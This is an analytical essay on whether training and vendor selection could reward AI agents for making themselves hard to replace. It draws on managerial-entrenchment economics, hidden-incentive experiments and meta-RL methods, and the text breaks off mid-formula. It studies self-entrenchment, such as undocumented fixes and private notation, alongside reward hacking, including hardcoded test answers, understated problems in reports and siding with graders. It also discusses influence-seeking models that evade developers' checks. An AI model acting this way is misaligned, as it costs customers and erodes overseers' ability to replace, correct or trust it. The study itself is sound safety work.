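# Would training and selection on long-running agentic work reward AI agents for making themselves hard to replace?

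## What self-entrenchment is, and what kinds of signal could reward it

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by acting on its surroundings. It runs code, edits files, searches the web or sends messages, then takes in the result and goes on to the next step. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a program that learned from large amounts of text to produce language and code. Ordinary software called a harness builds the model's prompts, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the work and repeats the cycle until the task ends. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness.

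AI agents can now work on a job for hours or days, leaving behind code, notes, configuration files and procedures. Whoever works on the job next, whether a person or another agent, inherits these. An agent is easy to replace if its work is in good order, but if only that agent can handle the work, a customer may keep it for this reason alone. Self-entrenchment occurs when an agent acts in ways that make it harder to replace without making its work correspondingly more valuable. The term doesn't imply intent. Whether the usual ways of training, testing and buying agents would favor such conduct depends on what they measure and what changes in response.

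### How agents learn, and how people choose among them

Developers shape much of an agent's behavior through reinforcement learning. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the agent takes an action and its environment (everything it acts on) returns a new state and a reward, a number that rates that state. The agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does. When a language model is the policy, this mapping depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training makes actions more likely if they were followed by high reward and less likely if they were followed by low reward.

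An episode is one scored run of a task. *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, counts the complete execution of a task as one episode. During an episode, an agent may call the model many times, use tools and change outside files before it receives any reward. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), the reward is either 0 or 1 and is given at the end, based on tests that check only the final state of the environment, not how the agent reached it. A tidy, commented script and an illegible one therefore get the same reward if both produce the right result.

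Other setups score more than that. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum that gives task completion the most weight and includes terms for things like following a style guide or using specific tools. A developer could add a term for readable documentation. Any score leaves some room for reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend, such as writing code to satisfy a faulty test.

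All these rewards are training signals, meaning scores that a developer uses directly to update the weights. A selection signal is a result that someone uses to decide which trained model, version or product to keep, release or buy, without changing its weights. The 2025 essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from reinforcement learning and then adds what it calls developer iteration. Companies test a model, decide whether to deploy it based partly on the results, and change the training if they dislike what they see. Training and selection can conflict, since a habit that earned reward in training may make the model fail the release test.

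If an agent handles a firm's invoices, its score on a practice task is a training signal, and the firm's decision to renew the contract is a selection signal. The renewal can also become a training signal if the developer trains the next model on renewal records.

### The rule for staying

A customer who compares the agent it has with a rival will stay when

incumbent's net value ≥ rival's net value − replacement cost.

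Net value is what the work is worth to the customer minus the price they pay for it. Replacement cost is what the customer loses in money, time and failed work by moving the job from one agent to another, or to a person.

Suppose a firm pays an agent to maintain the scripts that match incoming invoices to purchase orders. The agent is worth 100 a year to the firm, and a rival would be worth 110. If switching costs 5, the rival is worth 105 in the first year, so the firm switches. Now suppose the agent has left its scripts undocumented, so a replacement would need weeks to find out why certain suppliers get special treatment, and switching costs 15. The rival is then worth 95 in the first year, so the firm keeps the agent. The firm is right to do so at that switching cost, but it is 5 worse off that year than if it had switched at the lower cost, and the agent's work is no better than before.

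Entrenchment changes the firm's decision only when the rival's advantage is larger than the old replacement cost and no larger than the new one. If the cost had risen from 5 to only 8, the firm would still have switched and paid 3 more to do so, with no gain to the incumbent. If the rival were worth 95, the firm would keep the incumbent at any replacement cost. The period the firm considers also matters, because it pays the replacement cost once but gets the rival's extra 10 every year. At a replacement cost of 15, a firm that considers only one year stays with the incumbent. Over two years, staying brings 200 and switching brings 220 minus 15, or 205, so a firm that considers both years switches.

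### Good work, lock-in and sloppiness

A renewed contract doesn't show whether a customer is happy or just cannot easily leave. If the incumbent improved its matching and became worth 112, with the replacement cost still at 5, the firm would also stay, and would do better than with anyone else. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the replacement cost itself, for instance by handing the job to a successor and seeing what goes wrong.

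Vendors can also design lock-in into a product. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes "software production lock-in", in which an organization fits its development processes, knowledge bases, tools and tests to one AI model, agent framework or platform. This makes leaving harder whatever the agent does on a particular job. Self-entrenchment is the part that varies with the agent's conduct. If two policies run in the same product on the same job, any difference in how hard they are to replace comes from the policies. Some cases involve both kinds of lock-in. For example, a product may offer plain files and also a memory store that customers cannot export. The vendor designed the store, but an agent adds to the lock-in if it keeps its working knowledge there when a plain file would have worked.

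Some barriers to replacing an agent are also stronger than others. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can take over the labor of migration, such as mapping one data format onto another and testing the new connections, and that durable lock-in will come from context a customer cannot export or from counterparties who refuse to move. If that is right, messy code is a weak barrier on its own, because a capable successor can read and rewrite it. A stronger barrier would be information held only in the incumbent agent's memory, such as why one supplier's invoices must wait until the third of the month.

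Sloppiness is harder to distinguish from self-entrenchment, because both leave a mess. If bad scripts make the job equally harder for the incumbent and every rival, both net values fall by the same amount and the comparison between them doesn't change. The incumbent becomes harder to replace only if it copes with the mess better than its rivals do.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents have more trouble building on agent-written code than on human code. The researchers removed the bodies of functions from real software projects and had an agent restore them. They then gave the same model a follow-on task, starting from either its own version or the human original. Both versions had passed the same initial tests. Across four models and four benchmarks, the agents mostly did worse on agent-written code. The largest gap was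 for GLM 4.7, which resolved 45.2% of the follow-on tasks in one benchmark when it built on human code and 32.0% when it built on its own. A few pairings of model and benchmark showed the opposite, most clearly on a set of only 16 tasks. Because the models had trouble with their own code, the result looks like sloppiness rather than self-entrenchment. But the experiment never had a different model take over, so it doesn't show whether another model would have had even more trouble.

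### Hard cases

Whether work counts as self-entrenching can depend on what "without a matching rise in value" is measured against. Suppose an agent keeps thorough notes on the invoice scripts in a dense shorthand that only it reads well. The shorthand does no harm compared with keeping no notes, since a successor would have had nothing to read anyway, but it raises the replacement cost compared with the same notes in plain English. The fair comparison is with the nearest alternative the agent could have produced for similar effort, which here is the plain version. If the shorthand saves the incumbent 1 a year and adds 8 to the cost of replacing it, the notes are self-entrenching, however thorough they are, unless the agent also saves a plain copy.

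A custom tool can be better than what it replaces and also harder to leave. Suppose the incumbent writes its own matching engine, which raises the incumbent's value to the firm from 100 to 112 and the replacement cost from 5 to 15. The firm now has 112, where the rival would have brought it 105, so building the engine was good work with a side effect. If the engine adds only 2 to the value but the same 10 to the replacement cost, the firm stays with the incumbent at 102, 3 less than it could have had, and the tool is self-entrenching. Even when the engine adds 12, a documented interface might have brought the same benefit and added only 1 to the replacement cost. In that case, the other 9 gave the firm no benefit, and leaving out the documentation was self-entrenching even though building the engine was not.

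Time pressure can make self-entrenchment harder to identify. Suppose a script fails shortly before payments go out at midnight, and the agent patches it without documenting the fix. The patch is very valuable that night, and skipping the write-up may be the right decision. But if the pressure has passed by morning and the agent still has the reason for the patch in its memory but not in the files, it keeps itself harder to replace for no benefit by leaving the fix undocumented. That continued omission, rather than the patch, fits the definition of self-entrenchment. If the reason wasn't saved anywhere, the agent was merely sloppy, because it understands the patch no better than a replacement would.

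*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example of a narrow fix that made later work harder even for the agent that wrote it. The agent had to make a scheduling library written for Python 2 run under Python 3. The human developer had defined the names missing from Python 3 once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the task exercised. Later the agent had to make the library accept Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays. It succeeded on the developer's version, but on the version with its own earlier fix, 8 of 10 tests failed because the names were still missing in code unrelated to weekdays.

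### The human precedent

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, modeled managers who put a company's money into assets that they can run better than any likely replacement. The idea applies to anyone who values a job. Their examples include a secretary who keeps records in a way that is very hard for anyone else to figure out and a plant manager who is always in the middle of a project that only he can complete.

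In the model, a manager chooses how much to invest, I, at a cost of p per unit. The investment yields variable profits of B(I) per unit of managerial ability, which grow with I at a falling rate. Under a manager of ability a, the firm is worth a·B(I) − p·I before the manager's pay. A replacement has a lower ability b in this line of business and cannot undo the investment, so the firm would be worth b·B(I) − p·I. The investment costs the same in both cases, so when the board compares the two people, the difference is (a − b)·B(I), which grows with I. The manager negotiates pay only after investing, and the pay rises with this difference.

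Before subtracting the manager's pay, the firm is worth most if investment stops where one more unit earns just what it costs, at a·B′(I) = p, where B′ is the profit from an extra unit. Investing beyond that point still widens the manager's advantage over a replacement, which raises the manager's pay. A manager who owns only a small share of the company bears little of the cost of this extra investment, and so overinvests. For instance, a railroad chief upgrades the railroad when shareholders would be better off with a dividend.

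The board fires the manager when a replacement would earn the firm more than some amount C above what the incumbent earns. This is the same rule for staying as before, with C in place of the replacement cost. But C measures the board's leniency, which the model takes as given, so the manager tries to change the profit gap instead. Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, like the matching engine worth 112. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) later applied the idea to divisional managers, who try to make the company less likely to sell their division.

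Much of this fits AI agents. Like a manager, an agent uses someone else's resources, in this case the customer's files and working hours. The customer may be unable to judge a technical choice when the agent makes it, and may notice only later how dependent on the agent it has become. Irreversibility matters in both settings. Hiring workers does little to entrench a manager, because a successor can fire them, and writing a script does little to entrench an agent if a successor can rewrite it in an hour. Where customers compare the agent with a rival at renewal, its pay and tenure depend on being hard to replace, as a manager's do.

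Motive is also hard to establish in both settings. Shleifer and Vishny admit that data could hardly rule out the simpler explanation that managers invest as they do because they enjoy it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" broadly enough to include a tendency to close every open bracket in a piece of code, with no long-term goal behind it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, adds that different motivations can produce near-identical behavior in training but very different behavior in deployment. An agent that writes shorthand because it is quick may stop when a customer asks for plain notes, while one that writes shorthand to stay in place may find another way to make itself hard to replace. The customer's loss up to that point is the same in either case, which is a good reason to leave intent out of the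 definition of self-entrenchment, but predicting what the agent will do next requires considering its intent.

The comparison is weakest on the manager's personal stake. A manager knows that dismissal would end their salary and plans accordingly. An agent's earnings go to its vendor, and its training may include nothing that corresponds to dismissal. The episode ends when the task does, the tests check the files, and there is no customer to renew or cancel. When a real firm later drops the agent, the weights don't change and other copies of the same model keep running elsewhere. Anyone who claims that a policy would learn to entrench itself therefore has to explain how the benefit of staying in place would feed back into the weights. The behavior also has to occur in training before any reward can strengthen it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that many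 current models probably finish training without learning reward hacks that would have been reinforced, because they never tried them.

Selection can reward self-entrenchment under weaker conditions than training can. Suppose a vendor runs two versions of an agent, and customers of one renew more often because its work is harder to hand over. If the vendor keeps that version and retires the other, the more entrenching version stays in use, even though neither encountered a replacement in training.

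## How an incentive reaches a trained model

An agent may stand to gain from making itself hard to replace and still never learn to do so. Researchers worked out much of the reason using very small learners, before language models took on long jobs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes incentives that merely exist from those that training passes on to the learner. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behavior is "present" if the behavior would raise the learner's score. It is "revealed" if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is "hidden". The learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually performs the behavior.

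Their example is a news site whose recommender is scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the recommender would score better if the unpredictable ones left. This gives it an incentive to drive them away, but the incentive stays hidden if training scores each prediction separately and ignores who visits the next day. If the developers start keeping whichever recommender has the best accuracy after a month, they may reveal the incentive. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive readers away may be too hard, or because getting better at predicting clicks may raise its score more.

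An argument that hard-to-replace agents keep their contracts therefore shows only that an incentive for self-entrenchment exists. The incentive does not affect the weights of the agent that matches invoices as long as contract renewals play no part in training, however much money the vendor makes from them.

### A dilemma against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a test for hidden incentives out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In their version the agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

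| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

In the table, defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it always lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. An agent that cooperates with probability q averages (q − 1)/2, so cooperating more often always raises its long-run average.

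Cooperating here means investing in one's own future position, as an agent might by spending an hour today on a private arrangement that makes next month's work go better for itself. The researchers set the learners to count only the present reward, so a learner passes the test by defecting. If it mostly cooperates, it is acting on long-run consequences despite that setting.

Reinforcement learning usually scores an action by its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

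G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. One extra defection changes the return by 1/2 − γ, so cooperating gives a higher return when γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so only the immediate reward counts and defecting yields 1/2 more than cooperating.

The researchers trained agents with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. These agents almost always learned to defect, even though agents that cooperate end up in better positions and collect more reward. This happens because an agent that cooperated at the last step gets a bonus of 1 now, whichever action it takes. The bonus strengthens both actions, and on average the two effects on the policy cancel out, which leaves only the extra 1/2 for defecting to shift the policy.

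### How an outer loop brings out cooperation

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. At fixed intervals, an outer loop ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still counted only its present reward, and the rewards in the table stayed the same. Yet with large populations, the learners often cooperated more than they defected. Ranking the learners more often also increased cooperation, because it gave the outer loop more chances to act.

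PBT brought out cooperation even when T was 1, meaning that the outer loop ranked learners on the reward from a single step. Cooperation can therefore emerge even when the outer loop doesn't judge learners over a longer period than the inner training does. Krueger and colleagues explain this by noting that a single reward also reflects a learner's past behavior. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it gets 0, while a habitual defector gets −1/2. A cooperator that switches to defection gets 1/2 once, which is enough for the outer loop to copy it. If it keeps defecting, it gets −1/2 from then on and ranks below every steady cooperator.

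To test the effect of a longer period separately, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. So a longer period can reveal the incentive, and so can a single measurement that depends on earlier conduct. A vendor makes such a measurement when it compares two versions of an agent by their current number of customers, because that number depends on how hard each version was to leave in earlier months.

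Cooperation can also appear without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to ignore future rewards and choose at random 10% of the time. Such an agent mostly repeats its last action, so it usually cooperates right after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects right after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. Its estimates therefore credit each action with rewards that are due to earlier actions. In 3 of 5 runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

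That result is more fragile than it sounds. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 ended in cooperation. All of them started the agent with an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and getting −1/2, and in a state where it had just cooperated. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. When it did learn to cooperate, it kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps.

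Later theory helps explain why these runs look unsettled. In 2021 Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based learners, such as Q-learning, in problems where the reward depends on the learner's own policy. They proved that such a learner can converge to a policy only if every action it takes is optimal given that policy. Steady cooperation in the dilemma fails this condition, because an agent that always cooperates could immediately gain 1/2 by defecting. In the cooperating runs, the estimates for the two actions stayed close together, both near −0.07, with neither clearly higher. An agent can evidently keep cooperating for a long time without its learning having converged.

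### Readers who change, and learners who move

The researchers also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article to a reader raised that reader type's interest in the topic, and readers became more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the top article interested them. The recommender learned to predict clicks, and in half the experiments an outer loop compared 20 recommenders on accuracy every ten steps.

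With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and further, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. The mix of readers shifted faster too, typically ending with a single type after a few hundred steps. Some of this change would have happened anyway, because the designers built it into the site. But among recommenders of equal accuracy, those with the outer loop changed the readers more than those without it when accuracy was above about 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

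None of these learners resembles a modern agent. The policy in the dilemma was a single number, and the recommender was a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. The experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often an LLM agent would behave this way. But credit assignment depends on the update rule and the outer loop, and the same reasoning applies to a large model trained with the same rule.

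The researchers proposed context swapping as a remedy. With N learners and N copies of the environment, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive in that copy collects the benefit and gains rank relative to the one that cooperated. In the dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although up to 20% remained when ten learners were ranked after every step. Swapping also kept every Q-learning run from settling into mostly cooperating.

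On the news site, the method made no significant difference to how far the readers shifted under the outer loop, and without the outer loop it mainly hindered learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that setting because the copies of the site diverge, so what works for one readership may not work for the next. Training on jobs that change hands midway could have the same problem, since two firms' invoice scripts also diverge over time.

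### The span that training rewards

Developers usually choose an episode for convenience, such as a game of chess, a conversation, or a coding task. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this the intuitive episode and warns against assuming that training ignores everything after it. The incentivized episode is the period over which training actually rewards or punishes a model for the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can be at most six months, because no update can respond to later events. It may be much shorter, and determining its length requires looking at how the training works.

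Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that each day either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If the designers call a day an episode and use a simple policy-gradient method, the agent should learn to take the 1. If the next day's reward also reinforces the decision that made it possible, the incentivized episode is longer than a day, whatever the designers call it. Ordinary language-model training similarly adjusts the computation at each word to help predict later words, even though it seems to score one prediction at a time.

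An outer loop can also lengthen the span. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep the agent that does best in the last game. This favors an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one. But he expects such loops will often be much weaker than the training inside them. Choosing among 1,000 agents can only pick out one of 1,000 existing policies, while gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, can change every weight at each update.

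Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, defines an episode by reward rather than time, as the set of actions that share reward with the current one. If a model does a task and then gets a separate reward for honestly reporting its mistakes, the work and the report belong to different episodes, even in a single transcript. Several transcripts that contribute to one shared reward form one episode. When an agent hands its invoice scripts to another agent, whether their work belongs to the same episode therefore depends more on whether the second agent's result changes the first agent's reward than on whether the second agent starts a new run.

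*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes training for long office and computer tasks in which each episode gets a single reward for its final outcome. When the agent's working context fills up, the system rewrites it and begins a new segment within the same episode, so notes that help the agent continue after a rewrite can earn reward. Subagents, which do parts of the job, also belong to the episode, but their actions get no direct update from its result. A subagent that left its part in a state only it could handle would therefore gain nothing directly, even if the job then depended on it. The training also compares the number of steps taken among equally accurate episodes, which gives the agent a reason to skip documentation that isn't scored.

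Designers can also deliberately extend the span that a reward covers. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) divides a longer meta-episode into mini-episodes and reduces the reward in each one according to how often the agent has already chosen a mini-episode of the same length. This is meant to make the agent vary its choices, and it makes the reward for one mini-episode depend on earlier ones. A designer could use the same structure to score how useful the files from one run were in the next.

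*MONA* (2025), by contrast, uses short-sightedness as a safety method. It trains each step only on that step's own reward, so later success can't reinforce an earlier choice. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds approval for steps it expects to have good effects later. An agent trained this way gets no extra reward when its private notation later keeps a rival from replacing it, but it is still rewarded if the overseer mistakes the notation for good engineering.

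Carlsmith's definition of an incentivized episode covers only consequences that actually happen before an update. It leaves out a grader's predictions, though a grader can reward an action today because it predicts a result next year. Carlsmith notes that such predictions can train a model to pursue long-term goals on short episodes. If a grader gave high scores to invoice scripts that looked likely to win a renewal, and hard-to-replace scripts looked that way, self-entrenchment could earn reward even if no customer ever renewed.

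### Patterns that cause their own selection

Rewards, outer loops and release decisions all help determine which habits a deployed model has. The behavioral selection model considers these together. It attributes behavior to cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the network that make some actions more likely. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it causes lead to its selection, whether through a weight update or a developer's choice of which model to release.

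Whether training and selection reward a habit depends on which of its effects influence them, and how strongly. Suppose an agent habitually leaves the reasons for its fixes out of the files. If tests check only the final output, the habit affects reward only through the time it saves. If reviewers read the files before release, the habit makes developers less likely to release the model. If the vendor decides which versions to keep based on customer renewals, the habit may make it more likely to keep this one.

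Such a habit needs no aim, but the model also covers patterns that favor actions for their expected results. Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for a pattern that aims at selection itself or at something that leads directly to it. A reward-seeker aims at reward in the current episode. An influence-seeker aims to keep its influence over the model's behavior, even if that means less reward now. A schemer also works toward selection, but as a means to some further goal, often a long-term one, whereas an influence-seeker typically looks ahead only as far as the selection process extends.

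Developers could try to tell a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer the model high reward for harmful or useless behavior. A reward-seeker would take the offer even if the developers would then retrain the model or decline to release it, while an influence-seeker would turn it down. According to Redwood Research, developers who keep rejecting or retraining models that visibly seek reward may therefore end up with one whose misbehavior is harder to spot. The model may also learn to distrust the offer.

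Influence-seeking is the closest of these ideas to self-entrenchment, but resembles it only loosely. The influence here is a pattern's influence over the deployed model, which would be lost mainly if developers retrained or withdrew the model. Losing one customer's invoice work would hardly reduce that influence, and losing the work to a newer copy of the same model would not reduce it at all. An influence-seeker would have a reason to entrench itself with customers only if their decisions affected which model the vendor kept. It would also have a reason not to if messy files might draw the developers' attention.

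The evidence so far is for reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current misbehavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though the pattern is still somewhat incoherent. Its examples include hardcoding test answers and playing down problems in reports. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested the motive more directly. They used training on synthetic documents to make models believe that a grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, then measured whose preferences the models followed. The models' tendency to side with the grader generally increased during reinforcement learning. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to reward-hack, the average shift toward the grader was 86%, compared with 33% in the unmodified model. These experiments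 didn't test influence-seeking, because the models didn't have to choose between present reward and staying in use.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that selection for usefulness need not eliminate unwanted traits. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models AI systems that design their successors, with fitness equal to real usefulness plus success at manipulating evaluators. If the two traits evolve independently, and under some further assumptions, both rise toward the highest levels the systems can reach. The rule for staying similarly adds replacement cost to value, so a vendor that repeatedly kept the versions with the most renewals might increase both. The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because an agent that has trouble with its own code, as those that Patel and colleagues tested often did, becomes less useful as it becomes harder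 to replace.

A more basic criticism of the behavioral selection model is that fitness only partly determines a trained model's behavior. Training starts from a model that has learned to imitate human text. If the people who wrote that text usually explained their fixes, the model will tend to explain its own until some other habit occurs often enough for reward to strengthen it. Simplicity and speed also matter. Redwood Research considers influence-seeking plausible partly because one simple aim can serve in many situations. But it concedes that training might weaken any tendency to seek selection by means other than a high score, because the model would rarely act on that tendency during training.

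Developers also shape character directly by training models on descriptions of how they should behave, teaching them written specifications, or having them write examples of good conduct and then training on those. A model that has learned in this way to leave clear handover notes may keep doing so even if skipping them would score slightly better. Choosing the examples can be counted as a form of selection, so the behavioral selection model can still apply, but its predictions become less definite because they depend on the preferences of whoever chose the examples. Developers can also use inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the test is allowed, so that a high score is compatible with following instructions. Redwood Research names this as one reason fitness-seeking may not arise.

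### Four conditions

For training to reward self-entrenchment, four premises have to hold together:

1. Entrenching acts are available in training, and the model sometimes performs them.
2. The agent's score falls if someone replaces it.
3. Training credits that score to the policy that acted.
4. The gain is larger than the penalties, and larger than what easier ways to score would bring.

Once the acts are available, the rest can go into a rough formula. Suppose an entrenching act lowers the chance of replacement within the scored span by d, and replacement costs the agent a score of L. Training credits a share c of the difference to the policy that acted, and the act itself costs k in penalties and slower work. Training then favors the act when

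c × d × L > k.

Suppose someone replaces the agent in 10% of runs, and the agent loses its whole score of 1 when replaced. Writing undocumented scripts cuts the replacement rate to 5%. If the scripts get full credit for this drop, they add 0.05 to the expected score. But if they also lower the expected score by 0.06 because the agent loses track of its own work, training discourages writing them.

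The strongest objection to the claim that agents can entrench themselves during training is that training tasks leave little room for it. Many tasks start from a fresh copy of the files and delete everything at the end, so the agent can't build up a private memory or establish its own procedures. An elaborate strategy, such as building a tool that only that agent can run, may never arise. The objection is weaker for omissions, because every long task gives the agent a chance to leave out an explanation or use an abbreviation without defining it, and models do both without special effort.

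The most serious objection is to the premise that replacement lowers the score. If replacement never happens during the work that training scores, how hard the agent is to replace cannot affect its score. In the formula, d is zero, and so is the gain. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the limiting case, a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task and rewards completion in every situation. Even there, training may favor an agent that leaves out its notes, if that saves steps and shorter runs earn more. Then k is negative, and the work becomes harder to hand over as a side effect of saving steps, with no reward for preventing replacement.

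If an agent is replaced during the period that training scores, the effect on self-entrenchment depends on how the reward is assigned. If a chain of tasks gives one reward for the success of the whole project, and another agent takes over halfway, files that only the first agent can use lower the reward for both, so training penalizes self-entrenchment. Training rewards self-entrenchment only if the first agent scores more by keeping the job than by handing it over in good order, for example if each agent's reward depends on how many tasks it completes itself.

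Training may fail to credit a model for being hard to replace, even when a customer's decision depends on replacement cost. A renewal may come a year after the work, when the vendor has already trained a new model on other data. The incumbent and its successor may also share the same weights. If training updates those weights on both agents' results, one copy's gain from keeping the job cancels the other's loss, and the policy gets no net benefit. *Alignment by Socialization* counts it as selection when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one, but that choice alone changes no weights. The experiments with an outer loop show how a model can still get credit, since a vendor can keep whole versions with good results without knowing which earlier choices produced them.

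Even with all of that in place, an agent may gain more from better work than from making itself hard to replace. An agent that fails many of its tasks can gain far more by completing them than by lowering a small risk of replacement, and it can exploit faulty tests more easily than it can slowly make itself indispensable. Reviewers who mark down unreadable files make becoming indispensable even less rewarding. This objection may weaken as agents improve, because an agent that already completes nearly every task has less to gain from better work. On the toy news site, the more accurate recommenders were the ones that exploited the readers.

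## Rewarding success over a chain of tasks

Ordinary reinforcement learning stops counting rewards when a task ends, so the state in which an agent leaves its work doesn't affect its score. Several recent methods instead run a model through a series of attempts, tasks or conversations, and let success late in the series reinforce what the model did earlier. They aim to produce agents that learn from experience while in use. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, report that developers increasingly train agents to manage their own memory this way instead of writing the rules by hand. Such training could also reward an agent for arranging its work to suit itself. Whether it could reward being hard to replace depends on what carries over between tasks and who has to work with it.

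### Several attempts at the same task

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) introduced LaMer, a method that uses meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) to train a model on many tasks so that it gets better at adapting to a new one. Each trial allows up to three attempts at one task. Every attempt starts from the same initial state, and the trial stops at the first success. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong. By default, its next prompt contains the reflection and the record of the failed attempt.

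An action in attempt n receives the return

G = gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …

Here gₙ is the reward still to come in the current attempt, and each later g is the return of a whole later attempt. The discount factor γ applies between attempts and defaults to 0.6. Setting it to 0 would restore ordinary training. The reward in the next attempt also trains the reflection.

The researchers used LaMer to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, on MineSweeper and on a simulated web shop. Within three attempts, the model solved 55.9% of the tasks in Sokoban, 74.4% in MineSweeper and 89.1% in the shop, compared with 44.1%, 55.1% and 75.2% for the best ordinary reinforcement learning. But on the first attempt, LaMer did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in MineSweeper (44.1% against 52.0%) and in the shop (67.8% against 73.4%).

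An agent that gives up some reward now to do better later, like the cooperators in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, would produce this pattern. But both methods got the same total number of attempts, so LaMer's model practiced fewer first attempts, which could also explain the pattern.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, dropped the discount. Their method, ORBIT, always gives the model three attempts and counts the successes:

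R = s₁ + s₂ + s₃

Each s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The update compares whole trials, so every action in a trial gets the same credit, whichever attempt it belongs to. They trained on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested on two games outside the training set. On the third attempt, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes, against 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 59% of Mastermind codes, against 21%.

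ORBIT restarts the game for each attempt but keeps the full transcript of earlier attempts in the prompt. LaMer also carries over only text. In both methods, the reset removes all the work an agent has done, so the agent can't use that work to entrench itself. At most, it could write notes that are no use to anyone else.

### New tasks in the same surroundings

Jobs usually involve new tasks rather than repeated attempts at the same one. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of different tasks in one environment. The model alternates between solving a task and rewriting a short hint that goes into its prompt for the next task. In one game, the player uses four buttons to cross a frozen grid full of holes. The buttons' directions are shuffled for each environment, so a good hint records what each button does.

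In a chain of S tasks, the actions in task j receive the average of the current reward and all later ones:

Rⱼ = (rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S) / (S − j + 1)

Rewriting the hint earns credit from the tasks that follow, plus a small reward for the right format. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on chains of four tasks. Success rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. Success on the first task is limited because a player who doesn't know the buttons will sometimes step into a hole. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on simulated science and engineering problems, such as inferring the equation that governs a physical system. On later tasks in a chain, this model closely matched the frontier model Qwen3.8-Max.

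The hint is the only thing that persists because of what the agent does. The meaning of the buttons also persists, but the agent can't change it. Chen and colleagues hope that such training will carry over to coding agents that develop and maintain a repository over a long time. Such an agent's environment would include code it wrote earlier.

How a method divides credit also affects which habits it can teach. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, use chains of three tasks in which the model revises a "skill document" after each one. That document is the only thing that passes to the next task. They score the two kinds of work separately:

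solving task j: rⱼ

revising the document after task j: γrⱼ₊₁ + γ²rⱼ₊₂ + …

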